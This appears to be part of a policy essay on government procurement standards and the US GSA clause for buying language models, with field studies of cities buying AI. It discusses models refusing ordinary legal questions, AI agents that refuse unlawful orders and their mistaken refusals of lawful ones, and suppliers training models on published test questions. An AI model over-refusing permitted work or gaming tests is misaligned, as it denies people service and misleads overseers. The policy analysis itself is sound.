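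Agencies often judged deviations one at a time and missed how they combined. A short minimum password length may be tolerable on an isolated computer but is more dangerous if many users can reach the computer over a network and its wireless is on. Treasury OIG's *Treasury's Federal Desktop Core Configuration Deviation Tracking Process Is Inadequate* found that even monthly counts of deviations were not enough to manage them.

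It is harder to establish whether the settings made the government safer. In the Nextgov article, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training body, credits the Air Force's wider programme with blocking 85% of attacks, and says that the time to install urgent patches fell from 57 days to three and help desk calls fell by 40%. Paller advocated such purchasing rules, and the Air Force had introduced central management and new tools at the same time. Grimes thought that better tools explained much of the faster patching. Elsewhere in government, officials at two agencies told GAO that the settings had protected them from recent infections, but neither OMB nor the agencies had measured the effect on security or costs.

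The FDCC's successor relies more on trust. NIST says the scheme has no formal compliance process for suppliers, who test their own products and assert that they comply. Agencies may adapt the baseline to their needs. The last release of settings listed in NIST's *United States Government Configuration Baseline*, a log of changes to the scheme, dates from April 2015 and covers Windows 7 and older versions. Someone has to keep updating a detailed specification for a commercial product as the product changes.

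### Accessibility and suppliers' own reports

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act relies even more on suppliers' own statements. Since 2001 it has required federal agencies to buy and use technology that is accessible to people with disabilities, unless an exception such as undue burden applies. Its current technical rules draw on international guidelines for web content. A supplier usually fills in a standard template, stating whether its product "supports", "partially supports" or "does not support" each rule. No laboratory has to confirm the answers, although agencies can and should test products themselves.

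The rules vary in how easily a machine can check them. One requires ordinary text to stand out from its background by a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1, which software can calculate. Another requires images to have a text description that serves the same purpose for a blind reader. Software can detect a missing description, but a simple scanner would accept "chart" as the description of a chart showing the income limits that an applicant needed, so a person has to judge whether the description is good enough.

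Suppliers have a reason to judge their own products generously, and a busy purchasing officer may file the report without testing the product. GSA's government-wide assessment in 2023 found that agencies fell well short of what the law requires. Self-reports are still useful because a supplier may admit faults that the agency would otherwise have to find itself, and a false statement may give the buyer a legal claim. On their own, however, they are weak evidence of quality, and so are the fact sheets that some AI suppliers fill in for public buyers.

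### Spread to private buyers

Governments sometimes hope that a purchasing rule will change what other customers buy. Ada shows that this can fail, but it can also work. *Government green procurement spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studied Californian cities that required new municipal buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for environmentally friendly design and construction. It found that private developers adopted LEED more often after a city introduced such a rule, even though the rule did not bind them.

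Cities with green-minded residents are likely to have both green policies and green private buildings, so a simple comparison of cities would mislead. To address this, Simcoe and Toffel matched cities that had a policy with similar cities that did not, and followed cities over time. They also used instrumental variables, which isolate the part of the difference in policy that comes from causes unrelated to local demand for green building.

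Suppose, with invented numbers, that private LEED projects rise from 2 to 10 in a city with a policy and from 2 to 6 in a matched city without one. The estimated effect is the extra growth, (10 − 2) − (6 − 2) = 4 projects. Counting all of the first city's growth would give 8, twice the estimated effect. The real estimates show that the policies increased private adoption of LEED. NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, a summary of the research, adds that they led suppliers to invest in professional expertise in green building. An architect who learns the standard to design a library can use the same knowledge on an office block.

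The result applies only partly to AI. LEED already existed, private developers could gain from a recognised certificate, and architects and builders work locally, so one city's orders could noticeably change their skills. A single city's order would hardly affect the developer of a large language model, but it might affect the local firms that configure and test models, and their other clients could then benefit. The study also measured adoption of a standard, which does not prove that energy use fell, and a rise in certified AI products would likewise not prove that their answers had improved.

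### Why some standards worked

The federal standards differed in what they asked for, who checked it and how easily agencies could avoid it.

| Standard | Test | The state's position as a buyer | Waivers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, class C2 | Government evaluators | One customer among many for ordinary systems | Seldom needed, as standard products passed | Most large suppliers complied |
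| Orange Book, B2 and above | Government evaluators | Nearly the only likely customer | Agencies could buy lower classes | Few products |
| FIPS 140 | Independent laboratories | Large, with some private buyers asking for the same | None since 2002 | Wide compliance, slow certification |
| Ada | Test programs for compilers | A shrinking share of the software market | Often ignored | Lasting use mainly in defence, mandate dropped |
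| GOSIP | Laboratories and public registers | Small beside the demand for internet products | Agencies bought it and left it unused | Mandate dropped |
| FDCC | Automated scanners, tested by laboratories | Over 500,000 computers in the Air Force alone | Up to 130 settings at one agency | Partial compliance |
| Section 508 | Mostly suppliers' reports | All federal agencies | Legal exceptions | Uneven compliance |

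Testable requirements helped but were not enough, since GOSIP had tests and still failed. Independent laboratories made the evidence more reliable but did not create demand for the products. The Defense Department was a huge buyer of software, yet it could not get the wider market to adopt Ada. Strict limits on waivers helped the Air Force, which had a single chain of command and had tested its applications first. OMB had less control over 24 agencies with their own budgets and old programs.

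The successes differ from the failures most clearly in how close the products already were to compliance. Operating systems needed modest additions to reach C2, and Windows already contained every setting the Air Force wanted. The higher Orange Book classes, Ada and GOSIP required suppliers or agencies to move away from what other customers were buying. This fits the prediction that a buyer can get a product's configuration changed more easily than its core. It also limits how much credit purchasing rules deserve, because suppliers already close to a standard may have reached it anyway. The pattern is suggestive at best, because there are only seven standards and several had more than one of these conditions at once.

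### The security gate for AI services

Security is the main test an AI service must pass before US federal agencies can use it widely. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA runs, has assessed commercial cloud services since the early 2010s. A supplier documents how it protects its service, an independent assessor examines the protections, and the service receives an authorisation that other agencies can reuse. The supplier must then keep reporting on its security. An AI model can meet this requirement as a service in its own right or as part of an already authorised cloud platform.

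The requirements come from NIST's catalogue of security controls. A service that handles moderately sensitive data has had to meet more than 300 of them, although a redesign that began in 2025 relies more on automated evidence and less on long documents. A leak could expose thousands of families, so if the benefits agency were a federal body, the assessor would check who could reach the servers behind its assistant, whether the supplier encrypted applicants' incomes and addresses, and how quickly it repaired known flaws.

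None of them covers what the assistant tells those families. A service could satisfy every control and still give last year's income limit, guess the size of a household or favour one political party when someone asks about housing policy. FedRAMP's procedures for significant changes to a service exist to protect its security. A new model version running on the same servers with the same protections might answer eligibility questions quite differently without raising any security concern. An agency that treats the authorisation as general approval of the model would be accepting evidence about one thing as evidence about another, a mistake that GOSIP's purchase records also made easy.

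### Truthfulness and neutrality

For a Windows setting, unlike most model behaviour, passing the test is the same as meeting the requirement. OMB could publish all 674 settings in advance because a supplier that set the password length to pass the scan had done what the government wanted. A supplier can train its model on published test questions, so the benefits agency would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. Suppliers could then not check their products against the full test beforehand.

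Some parts of truthfulness, such as stating the correct income limit, still resemble a computer setting, and the agency could keep checking them much as the Air Force kept checking its computers. But while a network can force a Windows setting back to its required value, a system prompt only makes a correct answer more likely. The test result therefore has to be an error rate with a statistical margin, and the agency has to decide what rate to accept.

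Questions without an agreed answer require judgement, as the Orange Book's term "security relevant" did. Examples include whether the assistant should have mentioned an uncertain exception and whether its summary of a disputed housing law was misleading. Neutrality is even harder to test because reasonable people disagree about what a neutral answer would contain. A laboratory could check that a model's answers to mirrored questions about two parties are equally long and polite, but a model could pass while being equally wrong about both. An accredited laboratory can apply a definition consistently without resolving disagreement about the definition itself.

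Suppliers are probably nearer to compliance on truthfulness than on neutrality. Their private customers also want correct facts, and OpenAI already asks for honesty in its Model Spec, so a federal standard would push suppliers in a direction they were already moving. A government that wanted its own definition of neutrality might be asking a mass market for something most other customers had not requested, as the Defense Department did with Ada. Suppliers could more easily offer the government a separate configuration, as Microsoft did for the Air Force.

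A general rule that a model must always be truthful and balanced would also need a growing number of waivers, because it would forbid some legitimate uses. A police trainer might want a model to play a lying suspect, and a diplomat might want the strongest one-sided case for a foreign government's position. Someone would have to keep track of what the waivers allowed in combination. The benefits agency needs no such waivers for its income limits, so it could begin with a published rule for those, a secret and changing set of test households, and a laboratory that the supplier does not pay.

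## What AI contracts now say about model behaviour

US agencies that buy language models through GSA now start from a standard clause. Since 19 October 2026, GSA has required its contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts, to use clause 552.239-7001 for these purchases. The clause may go into shared contracts through which agencies spend tens of billions of dollars a year. In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, Tillipman (2026) expects it to become a template for other agencies. The changes across GSA's two published drafts and the final version show which demands on a model's behaviour GSA kept and which it dropped.

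### The orders behind the clause

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developers from building partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms and did not fix the breach, the supplier must pay the cost of taking the model out of service.

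Two memoranda from OMB tell agencies how to buy AI. M-25-22, from April 2025, covers AI purchases in general and tells agencies to guard against lock-in, monitor performance, and stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. M-26-04, from December 2025, applies the two principles to language models. At a minimum, an agency must obtain the supplier's usage policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. The agency may ask for more, such as the results of bias tests, but should avoid demanding the weights.

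M-26-04 also makes compliance with the principles a condition that matters for payment. A supplier that knowingly makes a false claim of compliance to get paid could therefore owe damages of up to three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. But neither the order nor the memoranda set an acceptable error rate or define a neutral answer precisely enough for a laboratory to test.

### Three versions of one clause

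GSA's first draft of the clause, released on 6 March 2026, covered every kind of AI system. The second draft covered only language models that process government data. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) opened it to comment from 17 June to 3 August. After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, which changes its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. A deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a rule, as Koses (2026) explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*.

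| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | Licence for any lawful purpose, no refusals based on discretionary policies | Narrower licence | Clause overrides conflicting supplier terms |
| Truthfulness and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to achieve both | Both, without that qualifier | "Reasonable efforts" at factual answers |
| Documents | Long list on request | Exception for trade secrets | Still include tests tied to "unbiased AI principles" |
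| Government's own tests | At any time | Kept | Kept |
| Changes | Trial of successor models, notice of harmful changes within 7 days | Renamed "Change Notification" | Notice of harmful changes within 7 days |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Same | At any time |
| Cost of removing the model | Supplier pays reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Screening based on risk | Some exceptions for open models |

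### Refusals and lawful use

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, whatever the supplier's usage policy. The Pentagon had ordered such terms for its own AI contracts in January, and its dispute with Anthropic over them had reached a crisis a week before GSA's draft appeared. The draft barred a model from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but stated that this did not require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights.

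These two sentences are difficult to apply together because a refusal can have several causes. Suppose a woman asks the benefits assistant whether she must declare money from her brother, and it replies that it cannot give legal advice. The draft prohibited this refusal if the supplier's filter or a hidden instruction produced it, but did not require the supplier to train the model differently if it had learned to refuse during training. The agency would see the same reply in both cases.

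*The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026) raises accuracy as the main concern about this term. Suppliers often block medical or legal questions because they do not trust the model to answer them well. Without the block, the model might give a confident wrong answer, and the supplier would then have trouble meeting the draft's separate duty of truthfulness. The draft did not settle who would bear the loss if an agency relied on such an answer. Removing refusals that only protect the supplier's reputation would do less harm, but the draft treated both kinds of refusal alike.

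The June version narrowed the licence for any lawful purpose, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the change. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the final clause without mentioning a ban on refusals. The clause overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This helps an agency only where the clause itself grants the right that the supplier's policy would take away.

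GSA's general terms for commercial products fill part of this gap. Koses sets out a version under which a supplier may not suspend the government's rights on its own authority, even during a dispute. After the award, the supplier may make only minor changes to its standard terms without the government's agreement. A change that lowers the level of service or limits the government's rights needs the government's signature. A supplier therefore could not hold the benefits agency to a usage policy it tightened midway through the contract, but it could still release a more cautious model without changing its terms.

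### From neutrality to reasonable efforts

The March draft copied the executive order's principles but left out its exception for partisan answers that the user requests. A contractor might therefore have been in breach if its model wrote a one-sided brief, even at an official's request. However, the draft only required the contractor to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles.

In June, GSA removed that qualifier. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* warned contractors that they could no longer excuse a breach by citing the developer's commercial practices, and advised them to check how their models handled politically sensitive questions. BSA, a software industry association, said the principles were infeasible to implement.

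The final clause drops the neutrality duty. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual questions with accuracy and objectivity, and the clause still calls for the model to acknowledge uncertainty. The word "train" extends the duty to training, which the March rule on refusals did not cover. But a reseller does not train the model, so the duty has little effect unless it also binds the developer.

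Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that GSA has cut the list of "unbiased AI principles" from the clause, but contractors must still supply documents and testing methods tied to those principles on request. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supports testing models for bias but does not know what that phrase means, and fears that officials could use it to exclude suppliers whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter text leaves less room for political pressure, though an official could still interpret "objectivity" to suit an agenda.

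Tillipman greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah". She also pointed out that GSA was limited in what it could change, because the executive order still binds the agencies. Suppliers will have to consult the order to find out what the remaining references mean. The clause does not address whether anyone can measure neutrality well enough to enforce it.

### Documents and secret tests

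Under the March draft, an agency could request descriptions of how a system makes decisions, its known biases, the supplier's testing methods and anything else the agency needed to monitor performance. But the supplier had to provide only "existing commercial documentation", so a supplier that had never measured how its model handles irregular incomes would have nothing to provide on that point. The June draft added an exception for trade secrets, which could allow a supplier to withhold information, as the Houston school district's supplier did with the code behind its teacher scores.

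The government's right to run its own tests is more useful, because the agency can run them without seeing trade secrets. In March GSA proposed letting agencies test the model at any time, in the configuration that government users receive. The supplier would have to provide tools to automate the tests. The government would own the test questions and would not have to reveal them or its methods.

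ACT (2026), a trade group for small software firms, objects that undisclosed tests expose suppliers to arbitrary termination. Tillipman accepts that suppliers would train their models on published questions, but she thinks the government should explain its serious decisions. She recommends defined criteria and a process for fixing faults. The benefits agency could do this by publishing its scoring method and fifty sample households, but not the real test. If a model fails, the agency could show the supplier a few of the wrong answers and then replace those questions.

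The data terms make it harder to fix the errors found in testing. The June draft let suppliers use government data to perform the contract but not to improve their models in general. If the agency reports 200 wrong answers about seasonal workers, the supplier may use them to fix the agency's system prompt but not to train its commercial model. The rule is reasonable because feedback can reveal how an agency works, but it pushes suppliers to correct errors through configuration rather than training. Contract theory already predicts that a single agency will have least influence over training.

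The final clause at least adds a definition that the drafts lacked. It protects "government usage context", meaning records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal, alone or in combination, how the government works. A log of server response times would normally fall outside the definition, but a log showing that thousands of applicants gave up at the question about lodgers would probably fall inside it. Tillipman had proposed a very similar test at a GSA listening session in July.

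### Notice of changes and the right to stop

In March GSA asked for something close to an acceptance test for each new model. The contractor had to make a reasonable effort to let the agency use the new model alongside the existing one for at least 30 days before a major change, or 15 days before a minor one. The benefits agency could have tested both models on the same households and compared the answers, but it would have had no right to keep the old model if the new one did worse.

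The March draft also required a record of the model's intermediate steps, including "model routing decisions with accompanying rationale". That record would have shown the agency when the supplier cut costs by sending a difficult question to a smaller, cheaper model, which a buyer usually cannot see. Will's account of the final clause mentions neither the trial period nor the routing record, so an agency that wants them should write them into its own order.

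The final clause does require the contractor to report, within seven calendar days, any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. In the March wording, the seven days ran from when the supplier identified the change. Suppose a new version raises the assistant's error rate by two percentage points on 1 June, the supplier notices on 20 June, and it tells the agency on 27 June. At 300 questions a day, the assistant will have given about 156 additional wrong answers over those 26 days, and the supplier will have met its deadline. The supplier could also decide not to report a two-point change at all, on the grounds that it does not make answers "materially" less truthful.

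The government can act quickly once it learns of a problem. The earlier drafts let it suspend a model until the supplier resolved performance issues, and the final clause lets it suspend use "at any time". This is a strong power for an agency with another model ready, but if the benefits agency suspended its model, every applicant would have to go back to the telephone queue.

The supplier now has less money at stake. The final clause makes it liable for decommissioning costs only when the agency terminates for cause, and caps that liability at 25% of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, the cap is $100,000. If switching suppliers cost the agency $180,000, the agency would bear at least $80,000 of that, and possibly more if the parties disagree about whether retraining caseworkers counts as "decommissioning".

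### Who in the supply chain has to comply

In March GSA made the main contractor, often a reseller, responsible for every upstream provider's compliance, even if they were linked only by an ordinary commercial agreement. Tillipman called this a "David and Goliath problem". A small firm that sells a document tool built on Claude would be responsible for Anthropic's compliance, though it cannot inspect or control Anthropic. The small firm would also be the easiest company to sue under the False Claims Act.

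The June draft assigned duties by role, such as developer or operator. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews objected that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause comes close to that. Its duties apply to subcontractors only if they handle government data. The developer must therefore accept the clause if the reseller sends applicants' questions to the developer's servers, but has no duties if the reseller runs an open-weight model on its own servers, because the developer never sees the questions. The main contractor must use best efforts to check its subcontractors and must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

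This spares companies that publish models from duties they could hardly perform. It also leaves the agency without a promise from anyone to train the model well. A reseller can give an open-weight model the right documents and change its instructions, but few resellers could retrain it.

GSA first proposed banning any AI component that a non-US entity had manufactured, developed or controlled. Tillipman asked whether a model would count as American if a US company had built it using data processed overseas. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) report in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that by June GSA had replaced the ban with questions about who controls a system and which governments could compel its supplier. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still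 feared the clause would exclude open-source AI.

The final clause relaxes the rules on foreign control for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. Contractors do not have to pass those rules on to suppliers of such models or of other open-source components. The exception does not cover open-weight models, whose developers withhold the training code and data. This distinction is sound because outsiders can look for deliberate faults more easily when they can see the training data. But few developers of leading open models publish all their training data, so the exception will help fewer agencies than it might appear to.

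### What the benefits agency could enforce

The final clause lists chatbots, so it would cover the benefits agency's assistant if the agency ordered it under a GSA contract. It would not normally cover a language model that a contractor's staff used internally to draft reports for the agency. A contractors' association, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), had asked for roughly this distinction between incidental uses of AI and purchases of AI itself. GSA partly agreed, but the clause still covers office software with AI features.

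The duties differ greatly in how easily the agency could prove a breach.

| Duty or right | What the agency would have to show | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of use | Nothing | Very good |
| Automated tests | The supplier blocked a test | Good |
| Notice within 7 days | The date and seriousness of a change | Fair, if the agency notices the change |
| Documents on request | The supplier withheld something it had | Fair |
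| Reasonable efforts at accuracy | The supplier's development work fell short | Poor |

The duty on accuracy is the weakest because it concerns the supplier's effort rather than the model's error rate. As a specification, it is hardly better than "Be accurate". Suppose one supplier tests its model carefully on benefit rules and corrects what it can, but the model still gets 8% of answers wrong. Another does no such work but has a better model, which gets 2% wrong. The first supplier has probably complied and the second may not have, even though its assistant is more accurate.

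The clause is far more exact about time limits and data. The March draft set a 72-hour limit for reporting security incidents and a 90-day period for keeping logs, and it listed JSON or XML as suitable formats for exporting records. This matches the prediction that contracts will be precise about what is easy to check and vague about what a model should answer. The test is imperfect because a government-wide clause could never contain one agency's income limits, which the agency would have to add in its own order.

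Where an agency puts its requirements for a model's behaviour in a contract could decide a dispute. Koses reproduces GSA's order of precedence for contradictions within a commercial contract. The schedule of supplies and services, which lists what the government is buying, ranks first. The supplier's own agreement, after GSA has struck out unacceptable terms, ranks third, and "the specification" ranks eighth and last. If the agency attaches a specification requiring the correct income limit in 98% of test cases, but the supplier's agreement disclaims all responsibility for accuracy, the disclaimer would prevail. The agency should therefore put the 98% requirement in the schedule, along with the method of testing and a deadline for repairs.

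The supplier may refuse such an unusual term, or charge more for it. But the requirement covers only a measured result from a particular configuration, so a reseller could meet it by improving the prompt and the documents, without asking the developer to change anything.

### European, Canadian and professional models

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI take a different approach from GSA's. Public buyers and legal experts updated these voluntary clauses in 2025 with support from the European Commission. The clauses come in a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for the rest. A system that assesses people's eligibility for public benefits is generally high-risk, while an assistant that only explains the rules may not be.

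Instead of GSA's general phrases, the clauses have annexes in which the parties describe the system's intended purpose and the levels of accuracy it must reach. In the full version, the supplier must also keep logs, allow audits, correct faults and help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people affected. For example, an applicant might learn which facts led to a decision and which different facts would have changed it. The annexes provide a useful specification of the system's behaviour only if the buyer completes them carefully, rather than copying in the supplier's marketing material. The main contract still covers liability, payment and intellectual property, so the clauses do not determine what a breach costs.

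Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires government departments to assess the impact of any system that makes or supports administrative decisions, and to meet stricter conditions when the impact is greater. If the software is proprietary, the department must secure the right to access and test it, and to let outside reviewers do the same. This duty falls on the official who buys the system, so a supplier's reluctance does not excuse signing a contract without these rights. However, the directive covers decisions about people, so it may not apply to an assistant that only gives information.

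IEEE 3119-2025, a standard from an international association of engineers, guides public buyers of AI through defining the problem, evaluating suppliers and their products, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. A benefits agency that followed it would identify which households need help before requesting a chatbot, and would plan who reads the test results in the contract's second year. The standard does not include a test of whether a model's answers are correct, and an agency could complete every step and still write a poor requirement. It may be most useful to offices that neglect their contracts after signing them.

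### Making policy by contract

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement As Policy*, argue that when governments buy machine-learning systems, they make public policy without noticing. Someone has to choose what a system predicts, which errors to accept and where to draw the line between two groups of people. If an agency treats the purchase as routine, the supplier makes these choices by default. The public cannot comment on them, and the agency may never explain them. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to bring expertise and public participation into these choices, and to buy systems whose decisions people can see and contest.

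The benefits assistant involves policy of this kind. When an applicant might qualify under a rarely used exception, the assistant can mention it and raise hopes that are usually disappointed, or omit it and leave a few valid claims unmade. Both replies could be true, so the executive order's requirement of truthful answers does not settle which one to give. GSA's clause does not settle it either, so whoever writes the system prompt will decide.

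Tillipman also objects to contracts as a source of rules because what the parties can enforce often depends on the technical controls they keep after the model is in use. An agreement may prohibit a practice that neither side can detect. She nevertheless supports many of GSA's aims. When she criticised the March draft, she wanted to keep data limits, testing rights, portability and notice of changes, and to remove terms that dictated how suppliers build and run their products. She also gives the best defence of a demanding clause, which is that most agencies lack the skill to negotiate their own protection, so a strong default may be the only protection they get. She argues that the government should respond by building that skill.

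Suppliers' objections are mostly about cost and access. PSC asked GSA to phase the rules in and warned that they would burden some firms disproportionately. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. After the final revision, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, told Will that several terms could still keep technology companies out of the government market. GSA replied that it had worked closely with commenters, reduced duplicate burdens and made the clause more commercially workable. The clause has been mandatory only since October, so it is too early to tell whether suppliers will stay away.

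The record of the drafts supports both sides. GSA published its text twice, held a listening session, adopted a professor's definition and dropped a duty that civil liberties groups and companies had both attacked. A private agreement between a department and a supplier would receive much less deliberation. But the most important choices are now made outside the published clause. Officials can test for any "other factors determined by the Government", using questions they do not have to disclose. A future administration could change what counts as bias by changing the questions, and suppliers would learn of the new policy when their models failed the test.

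### Models that refuse unlawful orders

An any-lawful-use clause lets officials use a model for anything the law allows. Tillipman notes that the government is the first and often the only interpreter of that law at the moment of use, since a supplier's remedies come too late to matter. She finds the same weakness in the limits OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon. They bar the "intentional" use of its system for domestic surveillance, but that wording may not cover information about Americans that the system produces while doing another task.

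In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues (2025) propose building part of the limit into the model, by designing AI agents that refuse to break important laws even when the person instructing them insists. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which obey their user and ignore the law except where it suits that user. They argue that henchmen are most dangerous in government, because they could carry out unlawful orders that have always needed people, some of whom refuse.

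Suppose the benefits agency's assistant has become an agent that can close cases. A manager tells it to close every claim with a missing document, although the law gives applicants ten days to supply it. Fifty caseworkers would take weeks to do this, and a few would probably object or call a lawyer. A fully obedient agent could close 5,000 claims overnight. An any-lawful-use clause does not authorise the order, because the order is illegal, but the clause does not stop the agent from carrying it out. A law-following agent would refuse and explain why.

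The proposal has serious difficulties. The law is often unclear, and a model may misread it. A supplier that trains a model to judge legality also brings its own interpretation of the law back into government work, which the Pentagon's policy was meant to prevent. Even a good model could make frequent errors. If officials give an agent 10,000 instructions a month and 10 are unlawful, a model that refuses 90% of the unlawful ones and 1% of the lawful ones will make 9 justified refusals and about 100 mistaken ones.

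The mistakes would do little harm if each refusal went to an agency lawyer who could overrule it in writing. One hundred short reviews a month would be worthwhile if they caught an order that would wrongly close thousands of claims. The lawyer could still approve an unlawful order, as officials continued with Robodebt despite legal warnings, but the agency would have a signed record of who decided and why. A requirement limited to clear cases would also be easier to test than neutrality. The agency could give the agent invented orders that plainly break the agency's own statute, mix in unusual but lawful ones, and count how often the agent obeys the unlawful orders or refuses the lawful ones.

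The executive order's two principles do not prevent an agency from asking for a model that refuses unlawful orders. But the officials most likely to give such orders have the least reason to buy one, and an agency that wrote the requirement into one contract could leave it out of the next. A legislature would therefore have to require it by statute.

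## Field studies of public agencies buying AI

A contract clause affects a model's behaviour only if officials include it and enforce it. Researchers have recently interviewed some of these officials, read the forms that suppliers fill in for them, and tested what a buyer can correct without the supplier's help. Most of this work concerns American cities and counties, which usually have less money and fewer specialists than a federal department.

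### Interviews in seven cities

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Most worked in IT or innovation departments, and a few were purchasing specialists. The researchers defined AI as any system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the interviews covered gunshot detectors and licence-plate readers as well as chatbots. Five of the seven cities could not build such systems themselves.

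The staff often lacked basic information about what they were buying. Suppliers had refused to tell them whether a system was less accurate for some demographic groups, whether its training data contained copyrighted material, or whether the supplier would train its models on the city's data. Suppliers also volunteered little. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the supplier.

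Agencies could not always use the answers they got from suppliers. A privacy specialist said her department asked suppliers for a model's R-squared, a measure of how closely its predictions fit the data, but did not know what value was good enough. The benefits agency would have the same problem if a supplier reported 90% accuracy and nobody had decided how many wrong answers the agency could accept.

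Cities often had to sign a contract before they could use a system, and after harms appeared, three employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. One city struggling to reach its supplier found that its contract allowed only five support calls.

The interviewees disagreed about who should test a system after the purchase. Four had done it themselves, while seven thought it was the supplier's job. Leaving it to the supplier saves the city work, but a supplier has little reason to report results that could lose it the contract. The supplier of one city's gunshot detector provided neither evaluations nor advice on doing them, so staff had to devise their own measures.

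Reviewers also differed in whether they could block a purchase when a supplier's answers were unsatisfactory. One IT leader, whom the researchers call Rebecca, worked in a city whose council had made an AI review compulsory. When a supplier told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, she refused the purchase. In some other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases that fell short of their standards went ahead.

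Johnson and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts and referrals, and large cities are over-represented. Small towns probably have even fewer people who can question a supplier. The researchers did not interview suppliers, who might have described some of the refusals differently. Many cities were writing their first AI rules at the time of the interviews, so practice may have improved since.

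### Ways around a tender

In a full tender, a city publishes a solicitation, scores the bids and negotiates a contract. At each step, it can ask how a model behaves. Johnson and colleagues found that cities often acquire AI in ways that skip some or all of these steps.

| Route | Example | What the city may skip |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchase | A subscription paid for with a city purchasing card | Tender, negotiation, sometimes any review |
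| Free tool or trial | An online chatbot or transcription service | The same, and staff accept the supplier's terms |
| Donation | Palantir's gift of predictive policing software to New Orleans | Competition between suppliers |
| Another government's contract | A city adopts terms that a state negotiated | Its own tender and usually its own negotiation |
| New feature in existing software | An AI note-taker in a video-call service | Everything, since the contract already exists |

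Price is a poor guide to the risks of AI, but a purchasing director told the researchers that cities use it to identify the riskiest purchases and exempt small ones so they can concentrate on those. One city paid only $5 for a trial of generative AI. An official in another city described an employee who had used a free transcription tool, which could have exposed residents' information to the supplier.

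That official's IT department often learned of cheap purchases only after staff had made them. Another city put everything, including donations, through a central review. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, by the same research team, suggests that cities with decentralised IT should either train each department to assess the risks or set up such a central review.

AI features in existing software are harder to control. Six of the 19 interviewees described trouble switching them off in software that their cities depended on. One city was uncomfortable with Zoom's AI note-taker and stopped paying for Zoom. This fits the prediction that buyers with a usable alternative get better results, because a city can replace a video-call service much more easily than its office software.

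Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities get most of their AI outside formal tenders, although their 19 interviews cannot establish a proportion. Contract records give a partial check. *Outsourced & Automated* (2023), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, draws on state AI contracts that EPIC obtained partly through public records requests. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) analysed the 621 contracts EPIC had collected and found that states had negotiated more than four in five of them through a single cooperative purchasing programme, NASPO ValuePoint. Most of the governments using these contracts had therefore not run their own tender. Free tools and card purchases seldom involve a contract, so the records cannot show how common they are.

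### What a clause for new contracts would reach

Suppose a city uses 100 AI tools (the numbers here are invented). Forty are free or cheap subscriptions, 25 are features in software the city already had, 20 came through other governments' contracts, and the city negotiated contracts for the remaining 15. If the city adds a clause only to new AI contracts it negotiates itself, the clause can eventually cover those 15 tools.

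Even that would take years. The state contracts in EPIC's collection last seven years on average. If the city's 15 contracts last as long and expire at an even rate, about two will come up for renewal each year, and the clause will reach half of them in three and a half years. In the meantime, suppliers can replace the models they supply under the older contracts and add AI to software that had none.

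A city can cover more tools if its rules apply to the use of AI as well as its purchase. Three of the seven cities in the interviews had set up an AI review outside the formal purchasing process, and such a review can cover free tools. San José's privacy office does something similar. According to Kim and Kesari, it approves low-risk requests without delay and carries out an impact assessment for high-risk ones, without a dedicated budget line. But these reviews bind only city staff. A city can forbid its staff to use a free chatbot, but without a contract it cannot require the supplier to give notice when the model changes.

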